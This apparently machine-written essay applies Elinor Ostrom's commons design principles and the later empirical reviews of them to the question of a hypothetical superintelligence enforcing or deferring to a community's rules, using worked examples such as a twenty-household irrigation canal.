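# Ostrom's commons principles when a superintelligence enforces or defers to community rules

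## The commons problem, the eight principles and the two roles of a superintelligence

A common-pool resource, or commons, is hard to keep people out of, and each person's use leaves less for others. Examples include fisheries, shared pastures, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation canals. In 1990 the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom published a study of communities that had managed such resources for generations, some for centuries, without privatizing them or handing them over to the state. She identified eight features of the arrangements that had lasted, which she called design principles. Several seem to address human limits, such as the difficulty of watching a canal all night or of knowing from a distant capital where the fish are. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, would not share those limits.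 The question is which of the eight principles a community would still need if such a system enforced its rules, or if it left the community to govern itself.

### What a commons is

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, distinguished a resource system, such as an irrigation canal, from the units people take out of it, such as the water that runs onto one farmer's field. A renewable resource lasts as long as people withdraw units, on average, no faster than nature replaces them. Two properties make this limit hard to maintain. Keeping people out is costly, though not impossible, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to everyone else. A weather forecast has only the first property, since any number of people can use it without depleting it, and a loaf of bread has only the second.

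The resource's users, whom Ostrom calls "appropriators", are the people with a right to draw on it. They have to divide what it yields and keep it in working order. Organising the upkeep is as difficult as dividing the yield. A farmer who stays at home while his neighbours clear silt from the canal still benefits from their work.

### Hardin's argument and his two remedies

The problem is usually called the tragedy of the commons, after *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an article in *Science* by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Hardin asked the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herdsman who uses the pasture. He therefore keeps adding animals, and the others do the same for the same reason. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Ostrom traced versions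 of the idea back to Aristotle.

Ostrom restated the argument as a game between two herders whose meadow can feed a fixed number of animals through the season. Each herder can graze half that number or as many as he likes. If both keep to their half, each makes a profit of 10. If only one overgrazes, he makes 11 and the other loses 1. If both overgraze, both make nothing. Overgrazing pays better whatever the other herder does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so two sensible herders end up with nothing when they could have had 10 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

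In a 1978 text that Ostrom quotes, Hardin gave two solutions to the commons problem: socialism, in which the state controls the resource, and a private enterprise system, in which private owners do. Other writers then advocated one or the other, often as the only solution.

To examine state control, Ostrom added a central agency to her game that fines a herder 2 for overgrazing. An agency that never errs solves the problem. She then supposed that the agency judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so it misses some who overgraze and fines some who do not. The herder's profits after the average fine are as follows.

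| What happens | No agency | Agency that never errs | Agency right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both herders keep to their half | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| He overgrazes, the other holds back | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| He holds back, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

In the last column, overgrazing is again the better choice whatever the other herder does (9.6 against 9.4, or −1.4 against −1.6). Both herders therefore overgraze and end up worse off than with no agency. If the agency is right with probability *p*, a herder who overgrazes expects a fine of 2*p* and one who holds back expects a fine of 2(1 − *p*). To deter overgrazing, the difference, 4*p* − 2, must exceed the 1 that overgrazing brings in, so *p* must be above 0.75.

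The case for state control therefore assumes that the controller knows how much grazing the meadow can bear, sees what each herder does, punishes without error and costs nothing to run. Ostrom thought that real agencies seldom come close to this. A superintelligence might, which is the main reason to revisit her principles with one in mind. But better information does not answer her second objection. She wrote that calling central regulation necessary leaves open what authority the agency should have and how anyone would keep it within limits.

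Private ownership also has difficulties. If the two herders split the meadow, they must pay for fences and guard the boundary. If rain falls on one half this year and on the other half the next, each herder is ruined in turn unless they set up a fodder market or some form of insurance. Such arrangements carry transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the affected parties, bargaining with them, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement. For fish or flowing water, it is unclear what division would even mean.

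Ostrom added a game in which the herders bargain first. They agree on how many animals each may graze and share the cost of an enforcer, and no contract binds them unless both accept it. The bargain is worth making as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost stays below 10. As in the state remedy, the enforcer is an outsider who never fails, but here the herders write the rule. If the enforcer asks too much or the terms rest on bad information, either herder can refuse, and the worst he then faces is the unregulated pasture. Ostrom offered this as one of several solutions and warned that herders can misjudge their meadow as badly as any official.

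Hardin's argument still holds for the case it describes. In a later essay, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. That describes a pasture open to anyone, but not one whose users have agreed on who may graze it and with how many animals, even if no user could sell his right to a stranger.

### Three places where users managed for themselves

Ostrom looked for managed commons, relying largely on other researchers' fieldwork. She limited her study to fairly small, renewable resources, each with between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. Among the lasting cases, the youngest institutions were more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

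Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its families own their gardens, grainfields and hay meadows privately, and hold the high summer pasture and the forest in common. They have known both kinds of ownership for at least five centuries, so they appear to have kept common ownership by choice.

Near Valencia, on Spain's dry east coast, eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of small farms. Water is short in most years. When it is, the farmers along a canal open their gates in a fixed order, and each takes what his crops need before the next farmer's turn.

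In Ilocos Norte, in the northern Philippines, irrigation societies called *zanjeras* build and maintain their own works. Nine of them share a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times, and members rebuild it by hand. In 1980 a working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour, and attendance was about 94 per cent.

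### The eight principles

In Ostrom's order, and in plain words, the principles are these.

1. Clear boundaries. Everybody knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Under articles that Törbel's residents signed in 1483, an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture by doing so.

2. Rules that suit the place, with burdens that match benefits. A Törbel regulation of 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The work or fees that an owner owes for the pasture usually rise with the number of cattle he sends.

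3. A say in the rules. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of Valencia's canals met in a monastery to draw up and approve their regulations, and farmers on those canals have gone on meeting to revise them.

4. Monitoring. Those who check on the resource and on people's behaviour are users themselves, or answer to the users. A Valencian farmer whose turn is coming waits near the canal, where he can easily see what the farmer ahead of him is doing. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol.

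5. Graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and rise with repetition, seriousness and context. In the fifteenth century the guards at Castellón, a Spanish irrigation community organised much like Valencia's, had authority to impose high fines. They charged a few pennies at most, and varied the sum with the gravity of the offence.

6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside a door of the cathedral. There are no lawyers, and the court decides on the spot.

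7. Recognition by the government. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own arrangements. When a Philippine law of 1976 limited water rights to individuals and legal persons, the nine *zanjeras* incorporated as a company, so that the federation could hold the rights in its own name.

8. Nested layers, for resources that form part of a larger system. Each of the nine *zanjeras* runs its own finances and internal affairs, and divides its members into teams of five to ten for work on the smaller canals. A board made up of the heads of all nine decides when to rebuild the dam.

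Ostrom presented these as regularities she had found in institutions that lasted, and called the list "still quite speculative". She was not prepared to say that a community must have all of them to endure. Nearly two decades later, in a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she described how she had arrived at them. She had spent weeks looking for particular rules that successful communities shared, and had found none. One canal allots water by the hour and another by the needs of the crop, and both have lasted for centuries. She found a pattern only when she looked at a more general level. She then checked that the failures did not show the same features. She doubted that the farmers and fishers had consciously had the principles in mind, and she wanted people to use the principles in practice "without using them as blueprints".

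That leaves much unsettled, even apart from the results of later tests on other communities. Ostrom selected her lasting cases for their longevity. In all of them, people lived side by side for generations, expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, and did not differ greatly in wealth or background. Their guards were also human. The cases are good evidence of what such communities did with the means they had, but much weaker evidence about a community guarded by a superintelligence that never sleeps or takes bribes. Applying a principle there requires knowing why it originally helped, for example by saving money and effort, using local knowledge or keeping power in check.

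### A canal with twenty households

In a hypothetical example, twenty households share an irrigation canal. Each household has a gate to its own field, and the gates open in a fixed order, once per round. This schedule is an operational rule, meaning that it governs how the resource is used. The households can change the schedule by voting at their yearly meeting. The rule that lets them do so is a collective-choice rule, meaning that it governs how the operational rules change.

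If a household opens its gate out of turn one night, the extra water adds 30 to the value of its crop. Each of the 19 other households gets a little less water and loses 3, for a total of 57. The group is worse off by 27.

The household that opens the gate bears none of the 57. It is better off by 30 whether or not its neighbours behave, which puts it in the same position as Hardin's herdsman. If all twenty households reason this way and each takes one extra turn, each gains 30 from its own turn and loses 19 × 3 = 57 to the others' turns. That is a net loss of 27 per household and 540 for the canal community. The group would gain only if an extra turn were worth more than 57 to the taker.

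The harm from any one theft is also spread thinly, with no neighbour losing more than 3. A neighbour who thinks only of that night's water therefore has little reason to spend a cold night guarding the gates or to start a quarrel. The Valencian farmers dealt with this partly through the order of turns, which put the next person in line, who had the most to lose, beside the canal at the right moment.

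### What the superintelligence would do

No superintelligence exists, so anything we say about a community living under one is an inference from human institutions, from theory, or from automated enforcement on a much smaller scale. We assume here that the system is competent and does what it is meant to do. This is a large assumption, but it lets us separate whether a community needs a given principle even with a reliable system from whether it needs the principle as protection against an unreliable one. A principle that is still needed under this assumption cannot be dismissed as merely a safeguard against faulty machines.

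In the enforcing role, the superintelligence detects and punishes breaches of the community's rules, or physically prevents them. On the canal, it could fine the household that opens its gate out of turn, or it could control the gates and keep them shut. Enforcement is perfect if it misses no breach, either because it catches every theft (perfect detection) or because it makes theft impossible (perfect prevention). Only perfect detection lets the household decide that taking an extra turn to save a dying crop is worth the fine.

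The rules in this role are still the households' own, whereas the agency in Hardin's first remedy itself decides how many animals may graze. The enforcing role is closer to that of the hired enforcer in Ostrom's bargaining game, with the cost of enforcement pushed towards zero. But her herders could turn down an enforcer whose terms they disliked, and whether twenty households could turn down or dismiss a superintelligence depends on arrangements made in advance. Without those arrangements, the danger is lock-in, a state in which rules or values persist because nobody can change them any longer.

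In the deferring role, the superintelligence leaves both rule-making and enforcement to the community and acts only at limits fixed beforehand. One such limit would be a rights floor, a set of minimum protections for individuals that a higher authority upholds even against the community's own rules. The households would guard their own canal and set their own fines, and some thefts would go unnoticed. The system would step in if, for example, the majority voted to cut one family off from drinking water and the rights floor forbade it. Somebody still has to decide where the limits lie, and a community that knows a far more capable system is standing by may behave differently even if the system never acts.

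Many workable designs would mix the two roles. The superintelligence could measure the flow at every gate and publish the figures, while the households decide what to do about them. It could enforce the canal's boundary against outsiders and let the members enforce the rules among themselves. Or it could act only on request, as a backstop. The households would then still do the everyday watching and scolding, which matters if outside control causes crowding out, a fall in people's own willingness to cooperate. The community would also need to decide early whose request counts. If any one of the twenty households can call the system in, a household with a grudge can trigger full enforcement against a neighbour for closing a gate late once, but if a majority must agree, a household that the other nineteen are cheating cannot get the system's help.

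## How strong the evidence for the principles is

Ostrom chose her successful communities for their longevity, so a fairer test of the principles uses communities that other researchers described, including some that failed. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the test that later reviewers have built on, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies published since Ostrom's book that dealt directly or indirectly with her principles.

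### The principles one at a time

Cox and his co-authors first scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored every study, and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The mean was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The nine abstract studies, which argued mainly from theory, averaged 2.33, while the 82 with field evidence averaged about 3.9. The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles scored slightly higher (3.97) than the 60 that set out to evaluate them (3.60), so admiration for her does not seem to explain the overall result.

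To assess the individual principles, the reviewers used 77 cases, each covering one or more communities that managed a particular resource. They coded a case as a success if its original author reported successful long-term environmental management, and a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action and management. They left the entry blank if the author was ambiguous. They coded each principle as present if the text showed that the community met it, absent if the text showed that it did not, and blank otherwise. They split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each, making eleven principles in all.

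| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it | Fitting cases per misfit | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Users clearly defined | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 5.3 | <0.0001 |
| 1B. Resource clearly bounded | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.049 |
| 2A. Rules suit local conditions | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 2B. Burdens match benefits | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
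| 3. Users have a say in the rules | 20 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.001 |
| 4A. Monitors present | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 3.8 | <0.0001 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 11.7 | <0.0001 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.019 |
| 6. Quick, cheap dispute settlement | 26 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 7. Recognition by the government | 28 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
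| 8. Nested layers | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.065 |

A case fits if the community succeeded with the principle or failed without it. The last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of an association at least this strong if the principle and the outcome were unrelated. The association is significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except nested layers, where it is significant at the 10 per cent level.

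The principles differ a good deal in how well they separate success from failure. Of the 28 cases whose monitors were users or answered to them, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 cases without such monitors. Government recognition separates the cases far less well, since 13 of the 20 failures also had it. Some of the weaker results may be due to chance, because running eleven tests carries a fair chance of a false positive. The strictest common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by eleven. Six of the eleven results would still pass (defined users, both parts of principle 2, a say in the rules, and both parts of monitoring), but graduated sanctions would not.

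### The principles in combination

Testing the principles one at a time cannot show whether they depend on one another. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries), with three people coding each case. They used a different standard of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that users had no problems with conflict or trust. The 39 communities that met it had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles, against 4.3 among the failures. Baggio and his co-authors write that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but their own breakdown gives success rates for these cases of 86 per cent in irrigation and 83 per cent in forestry.

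The study used qualitative comparative analysis to find which combinations of principles mattered. This method records whether each condition is present or absent in each case, then searches for the smallest combinations that go with an outcome. It requires data on every condition, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. Four combinations went with success. All four included clearly defined users, and most included a bounded resource, burdens that match benefits, accountable monitors and low-cost dispute settlement. One left out graduated sanctions and the fit between rules and local conditions, and another left out the users' say in the rules and government recognition. Communities may therefore be able to succeed with different combinations of principles.

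None of these combinations is well enough supported to rely on heavily. When Baggio and colleagues filled the gaps in the other 42 cases, first counting every principle with missing data as absent and then as present, their confidence in the particular combinations fell. Their broader findings held up better. No principle was enough by itself, and having more than eight greatly raised the odds of success for every type of resource. They also concluded that graduated sanctions and the two parts of principle 2 mattered most across all three types, although graduated sanctions had been among the weakest principles in the single-principle test, which used largely the same cases.

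### How far the results depend on the coding

Such disagreements are unsurprising, because coders must decide what a field report implies about matters its author may never have considered. For 12 of the 20 fisheries, for instance, Baggio's team found too little information to say whether sanctions were graduated. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons*, Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016) measured how well that team's coders agreed. Many of the scores were above 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually ask for 0.70. The coders agreed most about boundaries and least about nested layers.

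The counts also shift with the sample and the coding rules. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) covered 112 studies in an earlier version of their review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, and found 40 cases that supported graduated sanctions and 8 that did not. In the published version, the figures are 25 and 11.

Success is harder still to code. *Defining Success in the Commons* (Barnett, Partelow and colleagues, 2020) examined 45 reviews and large comparisons and found no agreed definition. The majority measured success in one dimension, most often the productivity or biodiversity of the resource, and most did not specify which social groups the success was for. The researchers who studied an oyster cooperative in Connemara, Ireland, had argued that labels such as "successful" and "unsuccessful" were of little help, yet both coding teams had to enter it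 as a failure. It had not met its stated aim of rebuilding the native oyster stock, though it had met its unstated aim of keeping aquaculture from spreading over important fishing grounds. In Mawlyngbna, India, forest governance was robust but the community was unequal. Anyone who bases a superintelligence's policy on these counts therefore adopts, perhaps without noticing, a notion of success that has more to do with the resource than with how its users fare.

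Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016), who defend the principles, reread nine cases that do not fit them in *An iterative approach to case study analysis*. Five were failures with at least eight of the eleven principles, and four were successes with five or fewer. They could learn little about the principles from the four successes because the reports left out so much. For one of these successes, in Zimbabwe, the coders had found evidence on only two principles.

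The failures are more informative. In the Indian forest community of Ranvahi, villagers patrolled around the clock and kept outsiders out, but did not punish their own members for breaking the rules. A non-governmental organisation had discouraged sanctions for fear of bad feeling, and villagers who kept the rules grew frustrated. Nine principles were in place, but the lack of penalties seems to have caused the failure. In the Yuracaré forest in Bolivia, people looked after their fruit trees and game but overcut mahogany once there was a market for it.

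Barnett and colleagues think these exceptions support the theory, because a crucial principle usually turned out to be missing on a second reading. That is a fair reply for Ranvahi, where the field researchers had themselves recorded the lack of penalties. It is weaker for the Yuracaré, because the team proposed to recode the rules there as unsuited to local conditions after seeing that they had failed to protect the timber. If overuse counts as evidence that the rules did not fit, then good fit will be correlated with success partly by definition.

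### Correlation and cause

Even perfect coding would not show what caused what. Two Indian studies that Cox and colleagues discuss reached opposite results on guards. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in the Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition the longer villages had employed a guard. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community-managed forests and found that those with a guard were in worse condition, which they explained by suggesting that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in poor condition.

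Another possibility is that some other factor produces both the principles and the success. Singleton and Taylor argued that the communities in Ostrom's successful cases could set up and sustain such arrangements because their members were "mutually vulnerable". If so, giving the same eight principles to twenty strangers on a new canal might achieve little. The reviews cannot rule this out because they have no comparison group of similar communities that lacked a principle merely by chance. Field trials of community monitoring have such a group, but they test only one principle.

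The range of cases is also narrow. Cox and his co-authors did not analyse large systems that no single community manages, and say they cannot settle whether the principles apply there. They think several plausibly do, including the principles that burdens should match benefits and that people affected by the rules should have a say in them. Ratajczyk and colleagues cite a critic, Araral, who suspects that Ostrom's theory may hold only for small, locally governed commons. They reply that researchers may not yet have gathered enough data on larger systems to tell.

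The evidence also has a gap on young institutions, as Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*. This gap matters here because any arrangement between a community and a superintelligence would be new.

Cox and his co-authors accept that the list is incomplete, since markets, group size and the type of government also matter. They recommend reading the principles as raising the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and the evidence supports that reading reasonably well. Cox's team found each principle in a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Baggio's team, using a different standard of success, found that communities with more of the principles did better. Both samples included plenty of failures. The evidence is much weaker for ranking the principles, or for showing that a community could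 safely drop a particular one.

### From human guards to a superintelligence

The correlations cannot show what would happen if a superintelligence enforced the rules without effort or failure. In all of these communities people did the enforcing, which took their own time and effort, and they sometimes missed or ignored a breach. A comparison between cases can only reveal the effect of something that differs between them, and no case had effortless, unfailing enforcement. More cases of the same kind would therefore not help.

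Suppose a survey of coal-heated homes finds that those with wide chimneys have the healthiest occupants. Nobody could tell from the survey alone whether a home with electric heating needs a chimney. They would also need to know that the chimney carries off smoke, and whether it does anything else the occupants need, such as airing the room.

The strongest result in the table, 27 successes out of 28, raises the same difficulty. Gautam and Shivakoti, as described by Cox and his co-authors, compared two forests in Nepal. At Jylachitti the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised them. At Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. One explanation is that guards grow slack when they answer to nobody who suffers from the theft. A superintelligence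 that works as intended would not grow slack, so if this explanation is right, the community could stop worrying about whom its monitor answers to. But supervision may also have let the users decide what the guards looked for and what happened to the people they caught. If so, supervision would matter more with a guard that no villager could outwit or dismiss. The result in the table fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

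Cox and his co-authors sketched one such mechanism but left a full account outside their review. Ostrom had assumed "fallible, norm-adopting individuals" who face an uncertain world. Her principles reduce the uncertainty, which allows trust to grow, and trust makes cooperation possible. A superintelligence that published every gate opening on the canal would remove most of the uncertainty about who was taking water, but the households would not necessarily come to trust one another. Laboratory experiments on outside enforcement are more direct evidence on this than the field cases.

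The field data weakly suggest that the role of a principle changes with how hard it is to watch people. Baggio's team found that clear rules about who may take part mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and that monitoring mattered more where the resource stays within reach, as in a forest or a canal. Farmers at the tail of a canal need only look upstream to see why their water is short, whereas boats on the open sea are hard to watch. However, the fishery cases had the most missing data, and the comparison is only between easy and difficult human monitoring, which is very different from monitoring that takes no effort and misses nothing.

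For the same reason, a designer should not use the table to decide which principles to give up first. Government recognition has one of the weakest associations with success, but 41 of the 51 communities had it, so there was little variation to learn from. None of those governments had the reach of a superintelligence, which could override a community's rules at every canal gate.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that when a community does well without one of the principles, some other mechanism may have served the same function. A superintelligence could be such a mechanism, but it could safely replace a principle only if it did everything the principle had done for the community, including things that none of the coders had a category for.

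## Separating the reasons behind each principle

A farmer in Valencia who waits beside the canal for his turn can monitor the other users for free, since he would be standing there anyway. A machine at every gate would remove that reason for having users watch one another, but there are others. The farmer sees whether his neighbours keep to the order of turns, which affects how willing he is to keep to it himself. He may know that the man ahead of him is slow because he is ill. And because he and the other users can dismiss the paid ditch-rider, the ditch-rider has a reason to do his job properly.

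To judge whether a community still needs a principle, a designer has to separate the reasons for it. The designer lists the reasons, supposes that monitoring, bargaining and enforcement took no time, effort or money, and sees which reasons are left. They fall into six kinds.

- Saving cost. The community gets the same result with less time, money or effort.
- Using local knowledge. People on the spot know things that a distant authority does not.
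- Tolerating error. Users forget, guards accuse the wrong person, and rules turn out to be mistaken. The arrangement limits the damage.
- Sustaining motivation. People go on keeping the rules, watching and turning up for work.
- Self-rule. People have a claim to run their own affairs, whether or not someone else would run them better.
- Checking power. Nobody who holds authority can easily abuse it.

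Self-rule is easy to confuse with checks on power. A village ruled by a wise and honest prince suffers no abuse, but it still does not govern itself.

| Principle | Saving cost | Local knowledge | Tolerating error | Motivation | Self-rule | Checking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Fewer people to watch | Users know who belongs | – | Outsiders do not reap members' work | Members decide whom to admit | – |
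| 2. Rules that suit the place, burdens that match benefits | Users pick rules that are cheap to check | Soil, rain and crops differ | – | Contributions seem fair | – | A few cannot load the work onto the rest |
| 3. A say in the rules | – | Users notice when a rule fails | Users can correct a bad rule | People keep rules they helped to make | Users make their own law | Users can overrule officials |
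| 4. Accountable monitoring | Watching comes free with use | Guards know people's circumstances | One watcher catches what another misses | Users see that others comply | Users police themselves | Users can dismiss a guard |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | – | Fines reflect the circumstances | A wrong or unlucky fine does little harm | Small fines cause less resentment | – | No guard can ruin anyone over one offence |
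| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | No lawyers or long journeys | Judges know the canal | Users can contest a wrong charge | People can make good an honest mistake | Users interpret their own rules | Users can challenge officials |
| 7. Recognition by the government | No petition for every change | Distant officials know less | – | Rules seem likely to last | The community may organise itself | Officials cannot overturn rules at will |
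| 8. Nested layers | Small groups settle small matters | Each level knows its own canal | A failure stays local | Small teams see one another's effort | Each level keeps its own affairs | No level holds all the authority |

Most of the entries paraphrase or extend reasons Ostrom gave in 1990. The self-rule column is largely an addition, because she was explaining why institutions last, not asking whether people are entitled to them.

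Setting the costs to zero removes everything in the first column. It also removes the part of the second that covers information outsiders lacked only because it was too expensive to get. Errors can remain even at zero cost. The central agency in Ostrom's herding game cost nothing to run, but a 30 per cent error rate still left the herders worse off than they would have been with no agency. A superintelligence might read every gate correctly and still enforce a schedule that the households had got wrong.

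### Where transaction costs come from

Coase (1988) argues in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* that firms exist because they save on transaction costs, such as the costs of finding a trading partner, striking a bargain and checking the work. If these costs were zero, a shipyard could buy every weld from an independent welder under a separate contract, but since they aren't, it hires welders and tells them what to do. The firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task on the market. Markets also exist to make trading cheaper, so in a theory without transaction costs they "have no function to perform".

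That is the zero-cost test applied to firms and markets. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Coase extended the test to law, concluding that much legislation would be pointless if transaction costs were zero.

The economist Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics with Ostrom, asked why some transactions cost more than others. He pointed to people's limited ability to foresee and calculate, their readiness to take advantage of one another, and investments that lose their value outside a single relationship. For example, a farmer who has dug a ditch to one canal cannot move it to another, so the canal's other users can demand more from him. A superintelligence could do a lot about the limited foresight, but the ditch would still be tied to one canal.

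Coase's best-known result is that when bargaining is free, a resource goes where it is worth most whoever starts with the right to it, and the starting right only decides who pays whom. On the canal with twenty households, an extra turn is worth 30 to the household that takes it and costs the others 57. If the others have the right to the water, the household would have to offer them at least 57 for the turn, which is more than the turn is worth to it, so the gate stays shut. If the household has the right to open its gate whenever it likes, the others will pay it between 30 and 57 not to, and the gate still stays shut. If the turn would save a dying crop worth 80, the gate opens in both cases.

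In a passage of his Nobel lecture quoted in the blog post *on coasean economics* (2014), Coase called his zero-cost result a "stepping stone" towards studying the real economy, where transactions have costs. The zero-cost test is similarly useful for isolating the effects of those costs, but it doesn't predict how a real canal would run.

### Costs in Ostrom's account

Ostrom criticised analyses of collective action that treat transaction costs as too small to matter. In her account, users considering a rule change weigh its expected benefit against the costs of agreeing on it and of monitoring and enforcing the new rule. They may keep a poor rule for centuries because replacing it would cost more than it would benefit them.

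The cost of enforcement also depends on which rule the community chooses. Anyone can see that a boat is out before the season opens, but to enforce a quota in tons somebody has to weigh the catch. Ostrom complained that analysts who assume an outside enforcer with no costs overlook this. If enforcement did become free, a community would lose one of its reasons for preferring seasons and fixed turns, and could consider rules that human guards could not have enforced.

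One of her Philippine cases shows how the test separates reasons that look alike from outside. Robert Siy, whose fieldwork she drew on, found that the nine *zanjeras* could have divided their water so that the lower ones harvested more and the upper ones lost nothing. One reason they had not was the time and energy needed to agree on a new division, an obstacle that effortless bargaining would remove. But a *zanjera* that received more water might also have had to supply more labour and materials for the dam. Easier negotiation would not provide these if the *zanjera* lacked them, and Siy thought the strain could weaken the whole organisation. The farmers also regarded the existing division as legitimate. Asked in a survey about their main irrigation problems, 65 per cent named the yearly damage to the dam, and nobody complained about how the water was shared.

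An engineer who looked only at the lost harvest could easily have blamed all of it on the difficulty of bargaining and given the problem to a better bargainer.

### When enforcement becomes cheap

Suppose the canal's 20 households have 100 chances to steal water in a season, and each theft leaves the group 27 worse off. Without a guard, they take every chance and lose 2,700. A guard who stops every theft but costs 3,000 is not worth hiring, because each household would pay 150 to avoid a loss of 135. If the same guard cost 30, each household would pay only 1.50, and hiring the guard would be worthwhile.

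This saving is the clearest benefit a superintelligence could bring to a commons, but it also changes which other rules seem worth having. Suppose washing tools in the canal does 200 of harm in a season. No community would pay a guard 3,000 to stop it. When enforcement costs 30, a ban appears to produce a net gain of 170, and so does a ban on every other nuisance that does the same harm.

This calculation leaves out what it is like to live under the ban. If each of the twenty households would pay 10 a season to avoid having its tool-washing watched and fined, that adds 200 to the cost of the ban, which then costs the households 30 more than it saves them. Fifty such bans would cost them 1,500. With a human guard, petty rules were too expensive to enforce, so nobody had to ask whether they were a good idea. Without that expense, the households have to ask, and they would also have to review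 their old rules, some of which they may have written expecting that nobody would enforce them to the letter.

This danger follows from arithmetic on invented figures, but Ostrom describes a case where monitoring for one rule made another cheaper to run. Users of the groundwater beneath Los Angeles settled how much each could pump, and a watermaster began recording everyone's withdrawals. His records made a tax on pumping much cheaper to run than it would otherwise have been. The tax may well have been worthwhile, but its cost had fallen for reasons unrelated to whether the pumpers needed it.

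### When agreement becomes cheap

Bargaining that took no time or effort would also affect how many people have to agree before a rule changes. The standard model comes from the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for his group before he knows what the group will vote on. He weighs the harm he expects from being outvoted against the time and effort of reaching a decision. According to their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because he could then block any decision. The time and effort rise with the number of people who have to agree. The best rule minimizes the total of expected harm, time and effort.

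As an invented example, suppose *k* of the twenty households must agree. Let the expected harm from being outvoted be (20 − *k*)² and the burden of deciding be *ck*², where *c* measures how hard bargaining is. The total is lowest when *k* = 20/(1 + *c*), so the best *k* falls as bargaining gets harder.

| Trouble of bargaining (*c*) | Households that should have to agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding |
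|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 12 | 64 | 96 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is Buchanan and Tullock's own conclusion. They write in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if decision costs became negligible, a rational individual should always support requiring unanimous consent. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they grant that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs matter, since one person decides without bargaining.

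On this model, a superintelligence's capability weakens the efficiency case for letting it decide without the community's participation. That case rests on the difficulty of getting twenty households to agree, and a system that could draft proposals, find trades and explain them to everybody overnight would remove most of that difficulty.

Unanimity protects people from decisions, but it does not help those who are harmed when no decision is made, a weakness the model does not show. Ostrom, citing Buchanan and Tullock, wrote more precisely that an inclusive voting rule reduces the losses of those whom the existing rules protect. If the schedule favours households at the head of the canal, giving everyone a veto preserves that advantage, and households at the tail keep losing water.

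A veto also lets a household demand money for its consent. Suppose that lining the canal with concrete would be worth 40 to each of 20 households, 800 in all, and would cost 300, for a gain of 500. One household refuses to sign unless the others pay it 400. The lining is worth 760 to the other 19, so they would still come out 60 ahead after paying that household and the whole cost of the lining, and they might give in. But if a second household makes the same demand, the two together are asking for 800, which is more than the whole gain. This deadlock doesn't come from the trouble of meeting or drafting. Calling it a decision cost and assuming it away with the rest would not show that the households could resolve it. Each household would still have a reason to hold out even if a superintelligence made negotiation instant.

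### Bargaining through AI agents

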